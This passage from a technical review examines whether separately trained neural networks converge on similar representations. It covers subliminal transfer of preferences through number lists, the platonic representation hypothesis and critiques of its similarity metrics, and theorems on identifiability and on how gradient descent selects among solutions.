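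Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this directly in October 2026. They used the 160-million-weight PolyPythias models and a family called OLMo. They first had to retrain two models, because the released PolyPythias variants that were meant to differ only in their starting weights turned out not to differ in them. (This doesn't affect the fifty runs that van der Wal and colleagues analysed, which are a separate set.)

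Researchers trained students on filtered number lists under many settings and counted how many had a stronger preference than every comparison student. The comparison students had trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
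| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different start, same text collection | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo, different start and text collection | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points. Every row was far above chance, so transfer doesn't require the same starting weights, data order, text, size or design. But it was much weaker between different models. In Pythia, the median gain fell from 35 points to less than 1 when both the starting weights and the data order changed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training on the number lists, which made the students worse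 at ordinary language.

In a second experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Transfer between different models was then about as strong as within one model, and occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is weaker evidence of hidden similarity than it appears, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's own name. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M.

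The number lists give better evidence, and they carry the preference partly through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's lists but was unrelated to the numbers around it. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. In OLMo they kept 5% to 36%. So in Pythia, much of the transfer comes from links between an animal and particular numbers. The weak transfer between separate runs suggests that they share a small part of these links.

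Sharing every weight didn't guarantee strong transfer either. When Tang and colleagues started teacher and student from the same early Pythia checkpoint, the teacher's preference transferred only weakly through number lists, even though the teacher had learned it almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply only at checkpoints from late in Pythia's training, at a different point for each seed. Training therefore seems to build much of what makes transfer possible, and the starting weights affect how much of it two models have in common.

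## The platonic representation hypothesis: convergence across architectures, data and modalities

Most of the networks compared so far had the same design and task, and differed mainly in their seeds. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks with different designs, trained on different data for different purposes, also end up with similar representations, even if one trained only on images and the other only on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the things that cast them.

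### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis contains three claims that could be true or false separately:

- **Similarity rises with capability.** Better models represent the same inputs more alike than worse models do.
- **There is an end point.** The rise leads towards one shared representation and doesn't level off partway.
- **The end point reflects the world.** The shared representation captures the statistics of the events behind the data, not just habits common to the people who build the models.

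Bansal and colleagues had already discussed the possibility that all successful networks represent the world in the same way. They called it the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. Huh and colleagues added the claim about what the shared representation is. Their experiments mostly test whether similarity rises with capability. They support the other two claims with an idealised mathematical argument.

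"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image models and counted how many of 19 visual tasks each could do at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied more.

### Neighbour overlap

Comparing an image model with a language model is harder, because they can't take the same input. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and treated an image and its caption as the same item. Their main score is **neighbour overlap**, which they calculated like this:

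1. Give each image to the vision model and each caption to the language model, and record the activations.
2. For each image, find the ten other images with the closest activations in the vision model.
3. For its caption, find the ten other captions with the closest activations in the language model.
4. Count the items that appear in both lists of ten, divide by ten, and average the result over all 1,024 items.

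Suppose an item is a photograph of a harbour, and we look at three neighbours instead of ten. The vision model puts it near a beach, a lake and a swimming pool. The language model puts its caption near the beach, the lake and a railway station, perhaps because people travel from both harbours and stations. The two models share two of three neighbours, so the overlap for this item is 0.67.

Two unrelated models would still share a few neighbours by luck. With *k* neighbours and *n* items, the expected overlap is

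chance overlap = k / (n − 1)

which is 10/1,023 here, or about 1%.

The highest overlap that Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was 0.16. This is about 16 times the chance level, but the two models still agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. The overlap rose roughly linearly as the language models got better at predicting text, and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. The highest scores came from CLIP, a family of vision models that had already learned from text because they were trained to match images to captions.

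Language models whose representations were more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. However, larger models tend to have both greater similarity and higher scores, so this doesn't show that the similarity itself helps.

Two choices by Huh and colleagues matter for the later dispute. First, they compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Second, they chose neighbour overlap as their main score after trying CKA and finding only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They had a sensible reason to prefer neighbour overlap, since the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter, but they made the choice after seeing the weak CKA result.

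### Why better models might become more alike

Huh and colleagues propose three causes.

The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. A network that only has to detect dogs can ignore almost everything else in a photograph, but one that must also name the breed, the weather and the country has to represent much more of the image. Predicting the next word of a text counts as many tasks at once, because it draws on grammar, facts and sometimes arithmetic.

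A larger network can compute more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Two large networks can therefore both learn that function, while two small ones may each learn a different approximation of it.

Networks that give the same outputs can still work differently inside, and a network with a billion weights could solve a task in a needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and that larger networks do so more strongly.

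The earlier evidence on these causes is mixed. The capacity argument assumes that there is one best representation, but in clock addition almost any handful of frequencies works, and separate runs end up with different ones. Clock addition is a single narrow task, so this still fits the idea that more tasks would narrow the choice. Fehlauer and colleagues found that separate runs of larger language models became similar again faster after diverging, as the capacity argument predicts. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers that were very large for their data, where the seed strongly affected the representations in a long stretch of layers.

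More tasks and more capacity should narrow the range of outcomes for any method that finds good networks, not only gradient descent. A preference for simple solutions could come from the training method, an added penalty such as *l*₂, or the network design.

### An idealised argument about co-occurrence

To explain what the shared representation might be, Huh and colleagues describe a simplified world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into text. Each event has exactly one image and one text, and no two events share either.

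They then consider a **contrastive learner**, a network trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. The best such network gives two observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

similarity(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is how often the two occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. The logarithm is called the **pointwise mutual information**. It is zero when two things occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they do so more often.

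For example, suppose lightning and thunder each make up 10% of observations. If they were unrelated, 1% of nearby pairs would be lightning followed by thunder. If the true figure is 8%, the similarity is log 8, or about 2.1, plus the constant. A network trained on images and a network trained on text would both learn this similarity, because the image of lightning occurs exactly when the word does. Their tables of similarities would be the same because they depend only on the events.

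Real data break the assumptions in several ways:

- **Images and texts don't match one to one.** Huh and colleagues ask how language could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models can't fully converge if their data contain different information.
- **The formula may be impossible to satisfy exactly.** The similarities have to come from multiplying lists of activations together, and not every table of numbers can. Huh and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it, and they call this condition somewhat strict.
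- **The argument concerns the best possible network.** It doesn't show that training reaches that network.

In this argument, the "world" means only the pattern of which observations occur together. If newspapers report plane crashes far more often than car crashes, a network trained on newspapers will learn the pattern of the reporting. Networks trained on the same newspapers could agree and still be wrong about how often each kind of crash happens.

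Two small experiments support the argument. In the first, Huh and colleagues estimated how often pairs of colours appear close together in small photographs, and placed colours that often do so near each other. They also arranged 20 colour words according to their representations in two language models. Both arrangements looked roughly like a standard map of how similar colours appear to people. In the second experiment, longer and more detailed captions increased the overlap between the representations of language and vision models, as one would expect if missing information limits their similarity.

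Huh and colleagues also caution that the same convergence had not yet appeared in robotics, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may never need a general representation. They leave open whether an alignment score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with much left to explain.

### How much of the similarity is chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common, and they found two reasons for this.

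The first is **width**, the number of units in a layer. When a layer has many units compared with the number of test items, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Width also inflates CKA between networks that are partly similar. If two networks share half of their variation in a particular simple way, their true CKA is 0.25, but the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of test items stays fixed. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) whatever the width.

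The second is **depth**, the number of layers. If a researcher keeps the highest score over all pairs of layers, a deeper model has more chances of a high score by luck. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 384 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by measuring chance directly:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that each image is paired with a random caption.
2. Repeat the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers.
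3. Do this several hundred times, and find the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. Call this threshold τ.
4. Replace the real score *s* by (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or by zero if *s* is below τ.

This correction can reverse a comparison. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. The corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.20, so the small model now scores higher.

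They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. Procrustes similarity, which they calculated for only 48 of the pairs, measures how well one set of activations fits the other after the best possible rotation.

| Score | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
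|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap after the correction, but it removed most of the evidence that CKA rises with capability.

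Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that depends almost entirely on the exact distances between very close items. After correction, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. This is weaker than the platonic hypothesis, because two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour.

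### Larger test sets

Neighbour overlap has its own problem because it depends on how many items are in the test. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe a study by Koepke and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave*, that used much larger test sets, including one of a million captioned images. The overlap between vision and language models collapsed when the number of neighbours was fixed at ten, and held up only when that number grew in proportion to the test set. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

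A larger test set with the same number of neighbours requires finer agreement between representations. Among 1,000 varied photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photo might be other animals, and a caption is enough to find them. Among a million, they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and a caption such as "a dog in a park" doesn't contain that information.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. As the sets grew, the typical overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from roughly twice chance to about 14 times chance. The similarity therefore shrank if measured by raw overlap and grew if measured by its ratio to chance.

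They also compared how quickly the overlap fell for different kinds of model pair:

| Pair of models | Fall in overlap each time the test set doubles |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models that differ only in seed | under 1% |
| Two vision models | about 14% |
| A vision model and a language model | about 33% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | 50% |

Only four of the pairs differed just in seed, so the first row is a small sample, but the contrast is large. Runs that differ only in seed still agree when the test requires finer distinctions, while models trained on different kinds of data agree mainly on coarse ones.

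### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once in comparing neighbour overlap with CKA. Neighbour overlap uses nearby items and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA uses all items and depends on the size of the differences between them. The trend could have disappeared for CKA because CKA includes distant items or because it depends on exact distances.

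To separate these, You and colleagues used a global score that ignores distances. It is based on each model's **minimum spanning tree**, the set of lines that connects all the items with the least total length. With 1,024 items, each tree has 1,023 lines. The score is the share of lines that appear in both models' trees.

On the same 204 pairs of models, this score had a correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. Like neighbour overlap, it stayed above chance after the correction and generally rose with model size.

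They then made both scores depend on distance. A shared neighbour or line counted fully only if its length was the same in both models, after adjusting for overall scale. The weight was

weight = exp( −|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| / τ )

where τ now sets how strict the comparison is. A smaller τ is stricter.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
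|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a stricter rule can only lower the weights. More informatively, both also rose less steeply with model size. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are related, near and far, but much less on the distances between them. They found the same pattern for video and text.

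### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argued in October 2026 that these studies disagree mainly because they test for different things. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is a very strong test. It implies agreement on the order of the distances, which implies agreement on neighbours and on spanning trees, but none of these implications holds in reverse. For example, if three items lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model, and at 1, 2 and 30 in another, both models give the fourth item the same nearest neighbours in the same order, but the third distance differs tenfold.

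The platonic hypothesis in its idealised form predicts agreement on all distances, but its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weaker tests. The hypothesis may still be true, but rising neighbour overlap can't confirm it.

Shi and colleagues also question the evidence from the later studies. A spanning tree always contains the line from each item to its nearest neighbour. For four towns on a road at kilometres 0, 1, 5 and 6, the tree has three lines, and only the one from 1 to 5 doesn't join nearest neighbours. In the pairs of models they tested, about 88% of the shared lines joined nearest neighbours, so the tree score mostly measured the same thing as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. Nearly all pairs shared more of the other lines than expected by chance, but it wasn't clear whether the number of these lines rose with model size. This weakens the case You and colleagues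 made for global convergence.

Their objection to Gröger and colleagues concerns the search for the best pair of layers. The chance level of CKA for a pair of layers is

chance CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

where D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, which measure over how many directions their activations spread. With 1,024 items, two layers with an effective dimension of 50 have a chance CKA of about 0.05, and two with 500 have about 0.49. When the correction covers all pairs of layers at once, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that are most alike. A family of models can therefore lose its trend because its larger members contain one layer with a very high effective dimension.

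Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changes with model size in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means that CKA rose with each increase in size, and −1 means that it fell with each increase.

| Language-model family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

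In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, and the trend remained. When they instead chose the layer in advance, either the middle or last layer, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

Their own results are fragile too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have only three sizes in this test, and three scores will fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before comparing models. At the halfway layer, the BLOOMZ trend for neighbour overlap was 0.84 with this step and −0.92 without it, and the trend for CKA was 0.70 with it and −1.00 without it. So the trend can reverse even for the score that had seemed most reliable.

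Two studies conflict over CKA with the standard bias correction. Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with capability vanished after they applied their own correction, while Shi and colleagues found that its trend within each model family changed by at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues pooled models from three families, which may explain the difference, but neither study settles it.

One result of Shi and colleagues also shows that vision and language models differ in which items are further apart, not only in how much further. If the models ordered all distances the same way and differed only in how they stretched them, a smooth adjustment of the distances would remove most of the mismatch. After a simple rescaling, such an adjustment removed only about 0.1% of the mismatch or less.

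### Untrained networks can look alike

Two networks can score as similar before any training, so the similarity found in all these comparisons may not be a sign that the networks have learned the same things.

A wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the similarities between its inputs, so two photographs with similar pixels get similar activations. Two untrained networks that receive the same photographs can therefore have similar tables of similarities, even though neither has learned anything. Training then moves each network away from this starting point, and not necessarily in the same direction. In the extreme case of the two-weight network, the two runs had a CKA of 1 before training began. The language models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied also began with nearly identical outputs and moved apart as they learned.

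Gröger and colleagues ran a related test on random inputs with no structure. When two unrelated random networks received the same inputs, their CKA rose with width, and the researchers' correction brought it down to zero. This correction may not be enough for real images. It shuffles the items to estimate how alike two models would be if their inputs were unrelated, but two untrained networks given the same photographs have related inputs. To show that training produced a similarity, researchers would also have to show that the trained models are more alike than untrained copies of them.

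Kornblith and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, but not untrained networks with each other, so their results don't show how much of the similarity between trained networks comes from learning. An untrained image model and an untrained language model should resemble each other less than two untrained image models do, because the pixels of a photograph have little in common with the words of its caption. The small overlap of 0.16 between vision and language may therefore be better evidence of learning than a much higher score between two image models.

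### Different models as different starting points

Different seeds cover only a narrow range of starting points, as the experiments with repeated training showed. The comparisons here cover a much wider range because they vary the architecture, data, training task and modality. If all these models reached one representation, that would seem to be plasticity on a large scale.

But plasticity belongs to a single process, and two models trained on different data with different losses went through separate processes, each reducing its own loss. They are more like two torpedoes fired at different ships. If both end up in the same place, the steering alone doesn't explain it, and the ships may have been close together. The platonic hypothesis is largely an argument that the models' targets are close together, because images and text describe the same world.

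The models are also less independent than they look. Of the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, 60 were versions of ResNet trained with contrastive losses. In their comparison of vision with language, all the models were Transformers. The language models came from three families, one of which, OpenLLaMA, is an open reproduction of another, LLaMA. Large text collections tend to draw on the same public websites. Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available chips.

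Similarities between such models could therefore come from shared ancestry, just as two species of sparrow both have feathers because their common ancestor did. A better test would use models deliberately given different designs and non-overlapping data, and would compare them with untrained copies.

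## What has been proved about when training runs must agree

An experiment can show that a hundred runs agreed, but it can't prove that the next one must. A few theorems give conditions under which separate runs must agree, mostly for networks much simpler than real ones. In several of these theorems, whether runs must agree depends on more than the loss, and the two-weight network shows why.

### A record of the starting point

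The network outputs *uvx*, and its loss is (*uv* − 1)². Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, called **gradient flow**, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its slope:

du/dt = −2(uv − 1)v

dv/dt = −2(uv − 1)u

Multiplying the first equation by 2*u* and the second by 2*v* gives the rates at which *u*² and *v*² change:

d(u²)/dt = −4(uv − 1)uv = d(v²)/dt

The two squares always change by the same amount, so the difference c = *u*² − *v*² keeps its starting value for the whole run. At zero loss *v* = 1/*u*, and solving *u*² − 1/*u*² = c gives the end point for a run with positive weights:

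u² = ( c + √(c² + 4) ) / 2

The run from (2, 0.1) has *c* = 3.99, so it ends at *u* = 2.06. The run from (1, 0.5) has *c* = 0.75 and ends at *u* = 1.20. Anyone with the final weights could compute *c* and so learn something about where the run started.

Gradient flow conserves *u*² − *v*² because the network has a symmetry. Multiplying *u* by a number and dividing *v* by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives a conserved quantity under gradient flow for each of several symmetries of neural networks.

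A small penalty on large weights destroys the record. This is the *l*₂ penalty from the experiments with bad starting points, also called **weight decay**. Adding λ(*u*² + *v*²) to the loss changes the equation for c to

dc/dt = −4λc

so c shrinks exponentially to zero. The two weights end up equal in size, and the penalised loss is lowest at *u* = *v* = √(1 − λ) or at the negative of both. With λ = 0.01, both runs end at (0.995, 0.995), and their hidden activations for *x* = 3 are both 2.98. A run from (−1, −0.5) ends at (−0.995, −0.995). The runs now agree on representation up to a sign, at the cost of an output of 0.99*x* instead of *x*.

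The task loss is zero everywhere on the curve *uv* = 1, so it gives no reason for runs to end at this point rather than another on the curve. The runs also take much longer to agree than to fit the task. With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, the run from (2, 0.1) brings its task loss below 0.001 in about 40 steps, while c takes about 1,700 steps to halve. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) argues that in larger networks, too, weight decay is the only force pulling the weights back in directions that leave the predictions unchanged.

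Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights has a similar effect. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights gives an expected loss of about 0.045 at (2.06, 0.49) but only 0.020 at (1, 1). *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analysed networks with two linear layers, meaning layers that only multiply and add. Two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representation. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task.

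### Equal outputs and linear maps

How much can two networks' representations differ if their outputs are exactly the same? Statisticians call a model **identifiable** if its output determines its inner settings. Neural networks fail this test because of permutation symmetry. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a weaker property for networks that calculate the probability of a label or token *y* for an input *x* as

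p(y | x) proportional to exp( f(x) · g(y) )

Here f(x) is the list of *M* activations in the last layer before the output, g(y) is a list of *M* weights belonging to *y*, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. GPT-2, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form. The proof is short:

1. If two networks give the same probabilities, they also give the same ratio between the probabilities of any two labels *a* and *b*.
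2. The logarithm of that ratio is f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)), so this number is the same in both networks.
3. Taking *M* pairs of labels gives *M* equations for the *M* activations. If none of the lists g(a) − g(b) is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have exactly one solution.
4. One network's activations are therefore a fixed matrix times the other's, for every input.

Step 3 needs at least *M* + 1 labels, and their weight lists must spread over all *M* dimensions. This is called the **diversity condition**. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units in the layer. A classifier with ten labels meets it only if its last hidden layer has nine units or fewer. The CIFAR-10 networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained had 64 units in that layer, so identical outputs would fix at most nine combinations of their activations. This is consistent with two such networks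 sharing roughly ten directions of activation.

The theorem is about representations, and it assumes that the networks compute the same function. Real training runs don't meet that assumption, as the PolyPythias models showed. Roeder and colleagues present the result as holding in the limit of unlimited data and complete training. In their experiments, the representations came closer to a linear relation with more data, larger networks and longer training. The matrix in step 4 can also stretch some directions more than others, which lowers CKA, and the theorem doesn't cover layers before the last.

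Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, reached a stronger conclusion in a narrower setting. Hidden facts, such as a fruit's ripeness and sweetness, define a point in a space of *D* dimensions. A network receives repeated noisy measurements of the point, possibly scrambled by a fixed function that loses no information. It must give the probability, for each of several straight boundaries, that the point lies on one side.

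If these probabilities are exactly right and the boundaries face in at least *D* independent directions, the network's internal state must contain the best estimate of the point. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.5, a probability of 84% means that the estimate lies 0.5 beyond the boundary. In two dimensions, the distances from two lines that aren't parallel locate the estimate. Without noise, every probability would be 0% or 100%, and the distances could not be calculated from them. With the usual output functions, a linear map can approximately read the estimate from the activations.

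This comes close to a proof of Huh and colleagues' argument that more tasks leave fewer workable representations. It also relates the representation to the world, not just to another network's representation. But it relies on a strong premise, that the network already makes ideal judgments on tasks with straight boundaries. Vafidis and colleagues did allow for some error. If the network's mistakes are independent and average out to zero, the error in the recovered estimate shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

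### Nearly equal outputs

Training never makes two networks' outputs exactly equal, so it matters whether networks with nearly equal outputs must have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they don't have to. For any KL divergence above zero, there are two networks whose outputs are that close but whose representations are not related by any linear map.

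The construction is easiest to picture with two hidden units, where each label's weights form an arrow pointing somewhere around a circle. A photograph of a truck produces activations that point along the truck arrow. If the arrows are long, the truck label gets nearly all the probability, whichever labels are next to it. Rearranging the labels around the circle therefore barely changes the output, but no single matrix can undo the rearrangement.

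As Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the vectors in a constructed pair of models, the CCA similarity between the models' representations stayed close to zero.

| Length of the label arrows | KL divergence between the outputs | CCA similarity of the representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Roeder and colleagues' proof uses ratios of probabilities, including very small ones. If one network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.00001 and another gives it 0.000000001, the difference barely affects the KL divergence or the loss, but the logarithms of their probability ratios differ by more than 9. Nielsen and colleagues proved as a corollary that two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss with unrelated representations.

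They found something similar in two ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a last layer of only two units. The truck images lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other, though the test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. Networks with nearly equal loss can therefore have different representations, but these two did not have nearly equal outputs, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

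Nielsen and colleagues proved a guarantee using a different measure of distance between outputs, based on the variance of log probabilities, which is sensitive to differences on unlikely labels. If two networks' outputs are within ε on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale where 0 means a match, is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of units in the layer. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.0005 for a layer of 1,000 units, and even the small CIFAR-10 networks were further apart than their threshold. In experiments on artificial data with twenty seeds per setting, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar representations.

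Cifuentes studied the same problem for abstract models of an environment, which have hidden states, receive actions and produce outputs with certain probabilities. With no restriction on the states, two models can behave almost alike and have very different structures. But if the states are vectors that change by linear maps, and each model is as small as its behaviour allows, the difference in structure is at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. This result applies to neural networks only if they contain such minimal models, and Cifuentes assumes that they do.

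### Which linear map a run ends up with

If two networks can differ by a matrix and still produce the same output, something other than the output must determine that matrix. Shi and colleagues worked out what determines it for the **linear autoencoder**, which compresses its input into a few hidden activations with a matrix *E* and reconstructs the input with a matrix *W*. Every solution that minimizes the squared reconstruction error keeps the same information, the directions in which the inputs vary most, but the hidden layer can encode it in any form that *W* can decode.

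Gradient flow keeps *EE*ᵀ − *W*ᵀ*W*, the matrix version of *u*² − *v*², constant. The formula for *u*² above also gives the amounts by which the hidden layer is stretched at the end of a run. Two runs from independent random starts therefore have a CKA below 1 with probability one, however much data they are trained on. The proof assumes that both runs reach the lowest loss and that the hidden layer has at least two units. With one unit, CKA is always 1, as in the two-weight network. Moderate weight decay, or forcing *W* to equal *E*ᵀ, leaves only one solution for each dataset, up to rotation.

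Simulations supported this. Shi and colleagues counted two runs as agreeing if their CKA was at least 0.99. Without a penalty, none of 48 pairs agreed at any finite dataset size, and none of 500 agreed with unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once there were at least 4,096 training examples.

They then trained image networks with a linear stage before the output, which the theorem doesn't cover. Weight decay again made separate runs agree on distances, in all 96 pairs at the larger dataset size. They had expected neighbour sets to agree unreliably without weight decay, but with 250,000 training images the sets agreed in all 96 pairs. They had also expected runs to agree reliably on distances when the linear stage started with balanced or very small weights and followed gradient flow, but this happened in only one of four settings.

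### Two contrastive losses

Even with unlimited data and a unique best solution for each network, two networks can disagree because they minimise different losses. Shi and colleagues proved this for two contrastive learners in an idealised world much like Huh and colleagues', with a finite number of possible observations and a true table of similarities that governs which ones occur together. One learner uses InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, and the other uses the spectral contrastive loss. Under a balance condition on how often observations occur, the InfoNCE learner recovers the true squared distances *D*, and the spectral learner recovers

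2 · ( 1 − e^(−D/(2t)) )

where *t* is a constant of the idealised world. With *t* = 0.5, true values of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The learners agree on the order of all distances, and so on every nearest neighbour, but CKA stays below 1 however much data they see. Two learners with the same loss agree on the distances too.

The theorem covers representations and reproduces the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported in real models, which share neighbours but differ in distances. It is a poor guide to actual training. In simulations of the idealised setting, none of 96 pairs agreed on the order of distances among eight inputs after 268 million examples, and 94 did after 17 billion. In image networks that Shi and colleagues trained on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbour sets. After a simple rescaling, the best order-preserving adjustment of the distances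 removed a median of 15% of the remaining mismatch. It could have removed all of it if the networks had differed only by the distortion the theorem allows. Shi and colleagues state that results on trained networks contradict several of their theorems' predictions.

### A proof of perfect alignment

Real training takes finite steps on random batches, which changes the conserved quantity even without weight decay. In the two-weight network with an input of 1, one step of size η multiplies c by

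1 − 4η²r²

where *r* is the error in the output. When the labels are exact, *r* soon falls to zero and c stops shrinking. If the labels contain random noise, *r* never settles at zero, and c keeps shrinking. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, c halves roughly every 7,000 steps.

To first order, SGD behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared size of the gradient. Among solutions with equal loss, it therefore tends towards those where single examples change the weights least. Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) uses this effect to prove a much more general result, explaining in detail a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025). If two networks both minimise the loss plus this gradient term, then in the limit of tiny steps every layer of one matches every layer of the other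 up to rotation and scale, so every such pair of layers has a CKA of 1.

The assumptions are as follows:

- Each network is a stack of trainable linear layers between two fixed, reversible matrices. The stacks can have different widths and depths, but must be wide enough to represent the target.
- The two networks see the same underlying data through different reversible linear maps, which stand in for different modalities.
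- The correct labels are a linear function of the data plus random noise that doesn't depend on the input.

An example shows what the theorem adds to weight decay. Suppose networks A and B each have two linear layers, receive an image's brightness and redness, and must reproduce both. The two properties vary equally and independently, but B receives the redness signal four times as strong as A does. The label noise is equal for both outputs.

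| What selects the solution | Hidden layer of A | Hidden layer of B | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | brightness, redness | brightness, 2 × redness | 0.86 |
| SGD with label noise | brightness, redness | 1.71 × brightness, 1.71 × redness | 1 |

Weight decay makes B split the factor of four equally between its layers, so its hidden layer is still off by a factor of two. Noise makes the first layer remove the distortion completely. This is why weight decay leads to agreement in Shi and colleagues' theorem, where the networks see the same kind of data, but to disagreement in Ziyin and Chuang's.

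Ziyin and Chuang list other ways to break the alignment. Gradient flow breaks it because the initialization fixes the conserved quantities. Transforming the labels differently for each network also breaks it, as does giving each network information that the other lacks. The loss can also curve so sharply at the perfectly aligned solution that SGD with realistic step sizes can't stay there. Almost all solutions with the lowest loss are unaligned, so in this model the agreement comes from how SGD selects among them rather than from the task.

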